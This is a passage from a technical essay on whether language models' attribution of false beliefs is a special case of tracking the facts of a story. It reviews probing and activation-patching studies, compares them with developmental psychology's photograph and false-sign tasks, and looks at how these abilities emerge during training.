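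People can hold inconsistent beliefs. Someone may believe that the library closes on Mondays, know that today is Monday, and still set off to return a book. A record that stores only whether they think the library is open today cannot represent this inconsistency. SymbolicToM would also have trouble with more direct contradictions, because it removes old information that conflicts with a new sentence.

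A list of separate statements, like those in OmniToM, can include conflicting beliefs, but it doesn't explain why the person set off for the library. A system can't solve this by adding everything that follows from the list, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. It would need an account of which beliefs people have in mind at a given moment and which conclusions they fail to draw.

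**Beliefs and desires.** Sally looks in the basket because she thinks the ball is there and wants it. If she wanted to stop Anne from finding the ball, she might look somewhere else. A common way to model such choices is to assume that a person picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s) U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability that the person gives to each possible situation s, and U(a, s) is how much they would value the result of the action in that situation. The record of beliefs supplies P, but says nothing about U.

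Beliefs are harder to infer from actions because actions also depend on what a character wants. If Sally opens the box, she may think the ball is there, or she may think it is in the basket and want to mislead Anne. A record can include desires as well as beliefs, and *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2016) sketches a minimal way to attribute goals. But to predict an action, an observer also needs a rule for combining goals with beliefs. Most false-belief stories make this easy by giving the character one obvious goal.

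### How much the reduction covers

A record with enough additions could cover all of these cases, but the additions make the reduction less informative. Any procedure that reads a story from beginning to end has some internal state and some rule for updating it. If the rule can include anything, even a complete theory of how people reason, then all story understanding counts as state tracking and premise 3 is trivial.

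A more useful version of premise 3 limits the rule to fixed calculations on information about each event, such as who witnessed it, who they thought the people involved were, and how much they trusted the speaker. This version covers out-of-date beliefs, mistaken identity and testimony. It also covers nested beliefs if the system records who observed whom witnessing an event. It does not cover what a character will infer, which of two conflicting beliefs will guide their behaviour, or what they will do to get what they want. Determining the information about each event may also require judgement, as the story of the apple and the pantry illustrates.

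Premise 3 is therefore true of the beliefs that most false-belief tasks test, but not of belief attribution in general. The witness rule adds only a small step to fact tracking, so a developer might be able to remove this kind of belief attribution without affecting the rest. Working out what a detective will conclude depends much more on general reasoning, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model worse at other tasks. But the model must first restrict itself to what the detective knows, and a developer might be able to disable that step instead.

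## How transformers work out what a character believes

For a developer to disable the step that restricts a model to what a character knows, the model must have such a step and keep it separate from the rest of its tracking. Researchers have looked for signs of such a step inside language models, first with probes and then by patching activations.

### Reading beliefs with probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One version says that Noor sees the swap, and another says that she doesn't. Zhu and colleagues added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and labelled it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor would think it true. The almond-milk statement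 is true in both versions, but Noor would believe it only if she saw the swap.

They gave these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the output of individual attention heads at the last token. The best probe for the actual state was 97.8% accurate, and probes on many other heads did nearly as well. The best probe for Noor's belief was 78.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and probes on most heads did no better than guessing. The ten best heads for predicting her belief were all in the same layer.

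Whether Noor would accept a statement depends jointly on which milk it names and whether she saw the swap. As with disc colours in Othello-GPT, a linear probe can't easily combine the two facts, so its success on Noor's belief, even at lower accuracy, suggests that these heads already combine them.

The result for the actual state is weaker evidence, because a probe can get this label right by recognising statements that describe the later state. In most of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the later state is a misfortune, such as wilted flowers or mangoes eaten by a monkey, so the wording of a statement may reveal whether it is true. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% accuracy on this label from the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, even though that model was barely above chance at following moved objects in stories.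 A model that tracks objects so poorly is unlikely to have a nearly perfect record of the facts.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. At the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, they replaced the output a with

a′ = a + ασθ

where θ is a direction taken from the probes, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it and α is the strength of the edit. Pushing towards "Noor thinks this is true" had almost no effect. Pushing towards "Noor thinks this is true, and it is false" changed many answers. The table shows the share of questions about the character's belief that two models answered correctly.

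| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no edit | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most reliable, because an edit that only made the model favour the original state would raise the middle column and lower the first. This seems to be most of what happened in DeepSeek, but Mistral became better at telling the two versions apart. The same edit also raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions in ToMi, which has quite different stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%, and left its score on a broad multiple-choice exam unchanged.

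Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the probing on the residual stream of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2 13B and about 60% in Pythia 12B, which was trained on far less data. Further training to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the real probes' accuracy was not just a result of the large number of dimensions.

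Bortoletto and colleagues then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect what the character believes. They added ten random tokens to the statement, or a second statement from an unrelated story. Two other changes should have helped. One specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, and the other stated the character's initial belief outright. They found that even changes that preserved the meaning could make the character's belief harder to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the actual state remained fairly easy to read. A model that kept a separate, stable entry for each character's belief should have been less sensitive to such changes.

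### Lookbacks in stories about belief

Probes can find a belief in a model's activations without showing how the model worked it out. Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole process, from the names in the story to the word in the answer. They wrote a set of very simple stories, called CausalToM, so they could change one element at a time. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one character believes is in one of the containers.

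Their main subject was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It answered about 95% of these questions correctly, and they studied only stories that it got right. Suppose that the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Their account runs as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model holds ordering IDs at the names of the characters and objects. Bob and the bottle are coded as first, and Carla and the cup as second.
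2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, together with an ID that marks coffee as the second drink. The vector at "beer" holds the equivalent codes for Bob, the bottle and the first drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their IDs reach the final token by layer 34. There, attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the code for "second drink".
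4. In layers 34 to 52, the final token holds this code, but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the code to attend to "coffee" and retrieve the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call the matching in step 3 the binding lookback and the retrieval in step 5 the answer lookback. In both, the model has made two copies of one code. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits where the model needs that information. When the two copies match, attention brings the payload to the pointer's position.

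The most persuasive evidence comes from a patch that produces an answer neither run would give alone. In the original story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.

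Beer is the first drink in the coffee story, so the model should retrieve it if the copied activations mean "first drink". It is the wrong answer to both questions, and the tea story doesn't mention it. If the activations had instead contained the word "tea", or a general preference for one character's point of view, there would be no reason for beer to appear.

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the model makes two copies of the same code. They replaced the activations at the names of the characters and containers with those from a story with the opposite order. On their account, this should change both the address and the pointer, which would still match, so the answer should stay the same. It usually did. When they repeated the swap but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. An edit that merely damaged the activations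 would be unlikely to have both effects.

Most of this is ordinary binding. Tang and colleagues' patch on the boxes task, which made CodeLlama answer "jade", revealed the same two stages, in which the model first retrieves a position and then a word. In the story about drinks, the model has to match a character as well as an object. But it would also have to match both to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which has nothing to do with belief.

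### Ignorance and false belief

The stories also differ from the Sally-Anne test in that no character ever holds a false belief. Each character acts on a different container, and nobody changes what another character has done, so each believes the truth about their own container. They also believe the truth about the other container if they could observe the other character. If they couldn't, they have no belief about it, and the correct answer is "unknown".

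The prompt also contains much of the reasoning, including the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe and the instruction to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. The core experiments therefore study how a model finds the entry for a character and a container, or detects that none exists. They don't require the model to keep a character's belief separate from a conflicting fact.

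Some of the stories add a sentence about who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob then knows the cup contains coffee. To find out how the model uses this sentence, Prakash and colleagues took stories in which the queried character could not observe the other character and patched in activations from versions in which the queried character could. A successful patch changes the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

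- Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23.
- Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31.
- Patching both places together worked from layer 10 onwards.

Between layers 24 and 31, patching either place alone was not enough. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback, in which the model creates a code for the visibility relation, keeps one copy at the sentence and sends another to the later tokens. If a patch replaces only one copy, the two no longer match. This is weaker evidence than the answer "beer", because patching either place alone might also fail midway through the transfer if ordinary attention moved the information gradually over several layers.

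It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character. When answering a question about Bob, the model could then use this ID to look up what Carla did, and so apply the witness rule. To test this, they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connections one layer at a time. The model still needed information from the earlier sentences after the layers in which it forms the characters' ordering IDs. This fits their suggestion but doesn't show what that information is.

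Stories with two characters can't show whether a model represents Bob as knowing what Carla did or as knowing everything, because both lead to the same answers. A third character would distinguish them, but when the researchers added one, none of the three models they studied could consistently answer the questions that involved visibility. All three could still answer when nobody observed anyone else, and in Qwen2.5-14B, the only one they examined further, the binding and answer lookbacks worked as before.

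BigToM provides a better test of false belief, because Noor can be wrong about the milk. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on it with Llama-3-70B. In one, they copied final-token activations from a story whose answer was "thrilling plot" into a story whose answer was "almond milk". Patching between layers 33 and 51 changed the second story's answer to "oat milk". "Thrilling plot" and "oat milk" were each the first of two states in their stories, so the patch had carried over the code for "first" between stories on different subjects.

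Swapping activations between a version of the story in which a character sees the change and one in which the character misses it also switched the model's answer. Patching activations at the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, and patching them at the question worked after layer 26. The sentence therefore seems to affect the belief mainly when the model processes the question. This is more like filtering a record of events than keeping a separate record for each character and updating it throughout the story.

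Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM results preliminary because changing a single element of a BigToM story makes it incoherent, which ruled out some of their experiments. They also found that the code for the answer's position lies along significantly different directions in BigToM and CausalToM, although it seems to serve the same function in both. The model may therefore have several versions of one procedure for different kinds of text. That could help explain why Bortoletto and colleagues' probes were so sensitive to wording. It also complicates premise 4, because even two belief tasks may not share components in the strict sense of using the same directions.

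### Two ways to fill one slot

In a July 2026 preprint, Steele and colleagues studied texts in which a belief and a fact compete directly. They distinguish asserted beliefs, which the text states, from derived beliefs, which the model must infer from what a character saw. "Anna believes the cup is blue" asserts a belief. A text that requires a derived belief might read: "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". The right answer is "blue", although the cup is now red. The order of the two painters varies at random, so Carol's belief is false in about half of the texts.

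They used a search procedure to find eight directions in the activations that controlled the answer for asserted beliefs, and eight for derived beliefs. Copying the activations along either set of directions from another text changed the answer to the colour in that text. They then swapped the two sets, using the directions for asserted beliefs on derived beliefs and vice versa. In models without instruction training, the swapped directions had between 74% and 97% of the effect of the directions found for that kind of belief. Random directions had no effect.

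The two kinds of belief therefore share much of the value slot, but not all of it. Only about three of the eight directions in each set corresponded to directions in the other, and these were similar rather than identical (cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 would mean the same direction). In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, the directions for asserted beliefs had only 47% of the normal effect on derived ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction training enlarges a part of the representation specific to working out the belief.

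To test whether derived beliefs involve an extra step, Steele and colleagues changed only which painter the observer saw. This switched the model's answer to the other colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When they instead added a sentence about who saw whom to a text that asserted a belief, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral. Visibility therefore affects derived beliefs but hardly affects asserted ones. Because the experiment changed the text and not the activations, it doesn't locate the extra step inside the model. Steele and colleagues think the step is the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, and that asserted beliefs skip it.

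The two kinds of information can also override each other. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone painting the object. When the character saw the painting, the model reported the new colour 91% of the time. When the character didn't see it, the model reported the stated colour 84% of the time. If the text restated the original belief after the painting, the model always reported the stated colour. It apparently followed the most recent evidence about the character's belief, rather than a fixed rule for ranking statements and observations.

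### Choosing between belief and reality

A slot can hold a colour without specifying whether it is an object's real colour or the one a character believes it has. To find out where the model distinguishes the two, Steele and colleagues used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They ended each text with the unfinished sentence "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is".

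Directions found using only questions about belief also changed answers about reality. Their effect was 87% to 95% as large as that of directions found for reality, depending on the model. The result held with materials instead of colours, and at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B. The slot therefore doesn't distinguish believed colours from real ones.

This is perhaps their least surprising result, since "blue" is the same word in both clauses and a model would gain little from encoding it in two ways. Premise 4 also requires more than a shared code for colours, because two procedures could write their results in the same format but share no other parts.

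The activations at the colour words contain information about which clause each word came from. A linear probe could tell a believed colour from a real one with perfect accuracy in almost every layer of the instruction-trained Qwen model. But changing the slot affected both answers, so the separation that matters for the answer had to come from somewhere else. Probe results alone might therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model stores beliefs separately at this point.

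They found it at the last token of the query. When the query was only "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour, red. The researchers then copied a small part of the last-token activations from another text into the text about the cup. In that other text, someone believed that a different object was a third colour, such as green. In every case, the model's answer changed to "blue", the colour the character believed the cup to be, rather than "green".

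The patch carried only an instruction to read out whatever value was believed in the current text. If it had carried a colour, the model would have output the third colour, "green". The patched directions are the belief router. The reverse patch, from a text about a fact into a query about Anna's belief, made the model output the real colour, and the directions involved are the reality router.

The routers are also largely separate from each other. When the researchers used one router to do the other's job, it had at most 28% of its normal effect in any model, below the 30% limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. Their directions were close to perpendicular. Deleting a router from an otherwise unedited run ruined the matching answer, so the model seems to rely on it normally. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to fiction and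 hypotheticals.

Beliefs about beliefs fit the same pattern, though Steele and colleagues tested each part on only one model. In texts where Anna thinks that Ben thinks something, the colour went into the same slot as an ordinary belief, but questions about it used a separate router. If this holds up, a model can reuse its storage for nested beliefs but needs a new way to select them.

### How far to trust the slot and the routers

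The case for slots and routers depends on the controls, which include more than comparisons with random directions. Steele and colleagues tested their directions on texts they had not used in the search. They randomised the order of the clauses so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Each text about reality and belief contained two colours, so a model could not copy the only available answer. Most of the models without instruction training needed worked examples to answer these questions, and the examples used different wording from the test so that the models could not copy a pattern.

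They also checked whether the belief router responded only to the word "believes". In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the router they found with "believes" worked equally well with "reckons" and "is convinced".

The main limitation is that the texts vary little. They use a few templates, a handful of colours and some short names, no character acts on a belief, and the model always answers with one word. Steele and colleagues describe their work as a set of controlled tests of a mechanism, not a broad measure of ability. The results for Qwen2.5-7B also depended on the sample. On only one of five samples did it pass both of the accuracy checks the researchers set for the texts about belief and reality, while the 14-billion-parameter version passed on all five.

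In one control, Steele and colleagues copied activations from a text about belief into a query that already asked about belief. This should have left the answer unchanged, but it partly disrupted the answer in the Qwen models. They attribute the problem to their method, which may have put the model into a state slightly different from those it enters when processing text normally. In Mistral, the patch preserved the answer about as often as a random patch did, so the control was uninformative.

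### What is shared and what is added

Prakash et al. and Steele et al. describe overlapping parts of the process in different terms. Their accounts and the work on boxes suggest the following comparison.

| Step | Question about a fact | Question about a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Link the items in the text | Ordering IDs tie an object to its box | Ordering IDs tie a state to an object and a character |
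| Find the right entry | Match the box in the question | Match the object and the character in the question |
| Fetch the value | Use the position to retrieve the word | Use the position to retrieve the word |
| Work out what the character saw | Not needed | Visibility lookback |
| Choose between belief and fact | Reality router, if the text contains both | Belief router |

The first three rows are nearly the same for facts and beliefs, which supports premise 4 for storage and retrieval. The visibility step appears only for beliefs. Routing appears in both columns, but as two separate sets of directions. If this is right, belief attribution is partly a special case of fact tracking and partly an addition to it, and the additions make the answer about a belief.

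The boundary between the last two rows is uncertain. Steele and colleagues suggest that a router may be similar to the pointer in a lookback. Selecting Anna's belief could then be much the same as looking up an entry marked with her name, which would make the router part of ordinary retrieval. Their experiments changed the vector at the end of the query, and they say confirming the connection would require testing how that vector affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

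The evidence for shared retrieval is also partly indirect. The evidence for the slot is direct, because the same directions changed answers about belief and reality in one model reading one text. The case for shared lookbacks rests on similarities between studies of different models. Tang and colleagues worked mainly on CodeLlama-13B, and Prakash and colleagues on Llama-3-70B. Neither study moved components between a boxes task and a belief task. The directions differed even between CausalToM and BigToM, so it would be risky to assume that they are the same for boxes and beliefs.

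All of the texts in the patching experiments also make it easy to tell whether a character saw an event, which is the hardest part of the witness rule. Either the text states this outright, or the prompt supplies a rule for deciding. A Sally-Anne story states only that Sally left the room. To work out what she missed, a model must infer that she couldn't see through the wall and that nobody told her about the move. None of these experiments traced how a model does that.

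## Whether the same machinery serves photographs, fiction and hypotheticals

The visibility lookback and the belief router seem specific to belief, but the experiments behind them compared beliefs mainly with plain facts. An old photograph, a painting or a signpost that points the wrong way can also differ from reality. A model with machinery specific to belief should handle these cases with different components, because they don't involve anyone's mind. If it uses the same components as it does for beliefs, belief attribution may be a special case of a broader ability to track content that differs from reality. Psychologists designed a test of this kind for children long before anyone tried one on a transformer.

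### Photographs and signposts

Zaitchik designed the Polaroid task, which replaces Sally's belief with an outdated photograph, to test why young children fail false-belief tasks. Some researchers thought the children didn't yet understand minds. If so, Zaitchik reasoned in an abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, they should not have similar trouble with a photograph. Three- and four-year-olds found the two tasks about equally hard on average, but a child's success on one poorly predicted success on the other.

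Autistic children, by contrast, did very well with photographs but often failed false-belief tasks (Leekam, 2016, *Social cognitive impairment and autism*). This fit the view of Alan Leslie, a co-author of the original Sally-Anne study of autism, that people have an innate mechanism dedicated to understanding mental states. Autism could impair that mechanism and leave the understanding of other representations intact.

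Josef Perner and others objected that the photograph is out of date rather than false. It correctly shows where the ball was when Sally took the picture, whereas Sally's belief is about where the ball is now. A child could therefore pass the photograph task by remembering an earlier scene, without understanding that something can misrepresent the present.

The false-sign task avoids this problem. A signpost points to the playground, where there is an ice-cream van. The van then drives to the church, and the child is asked where the signpost shows the van to be. Like Sally's belief, the sign now misrepresents the present. Leekam, who has worked with Perner and favours his reading, reports that typically developing children's scores on the sign and belief tasks correlated strongly, even after researchers controlled for age and photograph-task scores. Training on one of these tasks could also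 improve performance on the other, but training did not transfer between photographs and beliefs. Ten-year-old autistic children did as badly on a similar task with a false signal as they did with false beliefs.

The autistic children might have failed because the language of questions about signs is complicated, so Iao and colleagues designed a task without words. A child knows that an object is in one of two boxes, but not which one. Behind a screen, a signpost turns towards the correct box. Someone then swaps the boxes, and the child sees where the signpost points and has to infer that the object is in the other box. In the matching belief task, a woman who missed the swap marks the box where she thinks the object is. Autistic children with verbal ages of four to ten failed both tasks, as did typically developing children of three to five. They coped with control tasks that tested memory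 and self-restraint. Leekam concludes that their difficulty is with misrepresentation in general rather than with minds. But children can fail two tasks for different reasons, so matching failures don't prove that both tasks use one mechanism.

Brain imaging gives Leslie's side better support. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that stories about false beliefs produced more activity than stories about false photographs in the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain. Researchers still use this comparison to locate areas involved in theory of mind. In the version in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, people read ten-second stories about either a character who may be mistaken or an object, such as a photograph or map, that may contain false information. *Taking common ground into account* reports a typical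 result, in which belief stories produced more activity in the junction on both sides of the brain and in areas near the midline.

Perner's objection applies here too, because many of the photographs and maps are merely out of date. There is also evidence for a compromise proposed by Perner and Leekam, in which the left junction handles differences in perspective and the right deals mostly with beliefs and desires. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, an analysis of many imaging studies, found that false belief and visual perspective tasks both engaged parts of the left junction but shared no area in the right one. However, what another person can see is still a fact about that person, so these studies don't show that the left junction would treat a signpost the same way.

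### The photograph test in language models

For a system that only keeps records, a belief, a photograph and a sign pose the same problem, because each has an entry that later events don't change. Under the witness rule, a camera is like a character who sees the scene when the picture is taken and nothing afterwards. Perner's distinction between out-of-date and false representations doesn't affect how the system looks up the entry. A language model might therefore treat all three alike even if people don't.

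*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis by Sahin (2026), tested whether the same machinery serves beliefs and photographs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompts came in matched sets that varied what a character believed, what was true and which answer was correct. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. Intervening on these heads affected the model's answers for both beliefs and photographs. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches between representations and reality.

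This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one model. The thesis's public abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the heads matter as much for photographs as for beliefs. The heads might also detect only that a newer state has replaced an older one, which would be ordinary state tracking. Testing the model on a painting of something that was never true would help distinguish these explanations, because the painting has no earlier state of the world to recover.

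Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, borrowed the method of the brain-imaging studies. They looked for units (individual numbers in each layer's output) that responded differently to stories requiring theory of mind than to control stories. One of their four sets of stories contrasted false beliefs with false photographs, among other conditions. In 20 models, they then set the selected units, at most 1% of the total, to zero. Across all the models and sets of stories, this lowered theory-of-mind scores more than zeroing the same number of units that had responded similarly to both types of story.

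However, in the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined further, zeroing the units did similar damage to performance on the boxes task. They suggest that theory of mind may rely on shared mechanisms for entity tracking. Their method also ranked units by the size of the difference in activity, regardless of its direction, so some of the selected units may respond more to photographs than to beliefs. A difference in activity therefore doesn't establish that a unit, or an area of the brain, is for belief attribution.

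### One mechanism for many contexts

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that phrases such as "in the painting", "Alice believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" all open a mental space, a partial description in which a thing can have different properties while remaining linked to the same thing in reality. A cup can be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Alice's opinion. Formal semantics, which analyses meaning using logic, treats these phrases separately because they permit different inferences. A hypothetical concerns other possible worlds, and "yesterday" changes the time at which a sentence has to be true. Belief is a special case because it is opaque, meaning that someone can believe Superman can fly without believing Clark Kent can, even though they are the same person.

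The second preprint by Steele and colleagues, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tests which arrangement language models resemble. In three models with about 3 billion parameters each, the researchers searched for eight directions that made the model give the colour from one type of context, such as a hypothetical. They then used the same directions, unchanged, on texts with another type, such as a belief or a memory of yesterday. They measured the result with a transfer index:

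(F(other) − F(random)) / (F(own) − F(random))

Here F is the share of answers that the intervention switches to the alternative colour. F(other) uses directions trained on a different type of context, F(own) uses directions trained on the same type, and F(random) uses random directions. If these shares were 83%, 100% and 37%, the index would be 0.46/0.63, or 0.73.

The average index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. The averages for Qwen and Falcon3 barely exceeded this threshold, and each model fell below it on at least one of three runs. Directions trained on the past also switched 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for random directions.

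Some differences between contexts remained. The researchers sorted the contexts into four groups: belief and reported speech, hypotheticals and possibilities, the past and yesterday, and paintings, films and dreams. Probes trained to distinguish one context from reality were 89% to 92% accurate on other contexts in the same group, but only 53% to 76% accurate on contexts in other groups. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than the other groups were from each other. When the researchers changed the activations, directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

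Steele and colleagues think this supports Fauconnier's account, in which belief has no special status. But they never swapped one name for another name of the same thing in their texts, so they didn't test opacity, the property that most clearly sets belief apart in formal semantics.

The function of the shared directions is also uncertain. Most of the texts contained only one alternative to reality, so directions that only made the model ignore reality, without specifying a belief or a painting, could still transfer. Texts with nested contexts suggest that the model uses something more specific when it has to choose between two alternatives. For example, Alice may once have believed that the cup was blue but now believe that it is red. Directions that selected her past belief had no effect on answers about her present one, and vice versa, although both colours went into the same value slot.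 The researchers found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph, but leave open whether directions for two separate contexts, such as a belief and a painting, would also each affect only their own context.

The interventions may also have carried over a colour along with the choice of context, because the activations in the main tests seem to have come from texts with the same alternative colour as the correct answer. In a check that used paintings with a different colour, three Qwen models usually gave the colour in their own text and gave the copied colour at most 13% of the time. This reduces the concern, but the check did not cover transfer between types of context.

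The shared machinery may also handle values that a model has to infer. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions trained on derived beliefs had almost their full effect (99.6%) on questions about paintings whose colours the text didn't state directly. Part of the representation that seemed specific to inferring beliefs may therefore be used for inferred values in general.

A model can nevertheless use different directions to report a value and to reason from it. In one experiment, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions that completely controlled the colour Qwen2.5-3B reported had no effect on whom it assigned the object to. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where directions trained on the colour also changed 49% of the assignments. Predicting where Sally will look requires reasoning from her belief, so shared machinery for reporting beliefs and painted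 colours may not be enough.

### The belief heads

The best evidence for components specific to belief comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about how models work and tests them with experiments. In one project, the agents gave models prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles" and asked either what James thinks or where the final is really held. The correct answer to the second question is New Jersey, which the model has to know from training.

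In Pythia-1B, the agents set the output of attention heads to zero and found one head that mattered most for questions about the stated belief, and three others that mattered for questions about the fact.

| Heads removed | Right about the belief | Right about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| The belief head | 34% | 71% |
| The three fact heads | 100% | 21% |

Removing the belief head reduced factual accuracy only slightly and hardly affected the model's general ability to predict text. Removing randomly chosen heads made little difference. Wang and colleagues found similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models, but not in the smallest Pythia model they tested.

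The separation partly results from how the agents chose the heads. They excluded heads that were important for plain factual questions, and they accepted a belief head only if removing it lowered the other scores by no more than ten percentage points. Finding such heads is still informative, because the search could have failed.

The scores don't establish that the head represents beliefs. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that had lost track of James's belief would score about 50%. A score of 34% means the model usually gave the answer that matched reality instead. When the agents removed the fact heads, the model usually gave James's answer, even when the question was about reality. The heads seem to affect which of the two available answers the model gives.

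One of those answers is in the prompt, while the other comes from the model's memory. A head that copied relevant words from the prompt would help with questions about James's belief even if it had nothing to do with minds. The obvious control is a text that begins "In the film, the final is held in Los Angeles" and asks where it is held in the film. The study had no such control, since its questions were about plain facts, facts after a conflicting belief, and the belief itself. If removing the head also damaged answers about the film, the head would be using information in the prompt, or selecting a version of the facts, rather than handling beliefs specifically.

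### Several versions of the facts

The standard boxes task has only one version of the facts, which changes over time. Stories with beliefs, photographs or hypotheticals contain several versions, and the reader has to keep them apart. The evidence suggests that this wider ability is what belief attribution shares with other tasks. A model probably retrieves a value the same way in every case, but it must first select the right version, and directions for doing so transfer between belief and contexts that involve no mind. This is tentative because it rests mainly on an undergraduate thesis and a preprint about small models reading short templates. Even capable models don't always keep the versions apart. Steele and colleagues found that when a text said both what Alice might believe and what she does believe, models often gave her actual belief when asked about either.

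If the ability is shared in this way, more of the training text encourages it than the earlier estimate suggested, since that estimate counted only false beliefs. People also write about the past, their plans, rumours, dreams and things that might have happened, and predicting this text well requires keeping those situations separate from what is true now. A model could learn from such text to keep different versions of the world separate, then use the same ability to track Sally's false belief.

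A model could keep versions apart and still be wrong about what belongs in each one. A text usually states what a painting shows, but a reader often has to infer what Sally believes.

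## Whether fact tracking and belief attribution improve and fail together

Researchers have intervened on belief attribution only in open models reading short, simple texts. Behavioural tests give weaker evidence about mechanisms, but they are easier to run on many models. If belief attribution is a special case of state tracking, a model that can't report the facts of a story shouldn't be able to report what the characters think. Many of the mistakes models make about beliefs should come from mistakes about facts, and training on one task should help with the other.

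A model could track facts well and still fail false-belief stories, because these also require it to leave out what the character didn't see. A model that skipped this step would answer that Sally thinks the ball is in the box, but it would still be right about any character who saw everything. Errors about characters who saw everything are therefore especially revealing, because skipping the step can't explain them.

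### Facts before beliefs

Rivière and colleagues tested models from two families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, throughout training on 192 short passages based on 12 scenarios. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge, either while he is away or before he leaves, as he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The passages also vary the order in which they mention the two locations, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the last one.

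To test knowledge of the facts, the researchers replaced the last sentence with sentences about where the object was at the start or end of the story, who first placed it and who moved it.

Every Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance on the belief passages, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, but only late in pretraining. The OLMo 2 models were trained on at least 13 times as much text as the Pythia models, so success seems to require both a large model and a lot of data. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs and reached a higher level.

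Averaged over training, Pythia 12B favoured the object's final location in 66% of the passages where the character missed the move and 64% of those where the character saw it. Whether the character saw the move therefore made almost no difference. Yet the fully trained model outscored people on the stories about tidying a room. Those stories may be easier, but the contrast suggests a model can track facts without attributing beliefs.

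In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) used a program to generate stories with matching questions about the world and about mental states. Most models answered the questions about the world more accurately. The special-case claim implies this order, but the result only weakly supports the claim, because models may learn a harder task later even if it uses entirely different components.

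### Errors about characters who know

OLMo 2 13B made many errors that a missing step can't explain. The table shows how often it favoured the object's first location, averaged over pretraining.

| Last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% |

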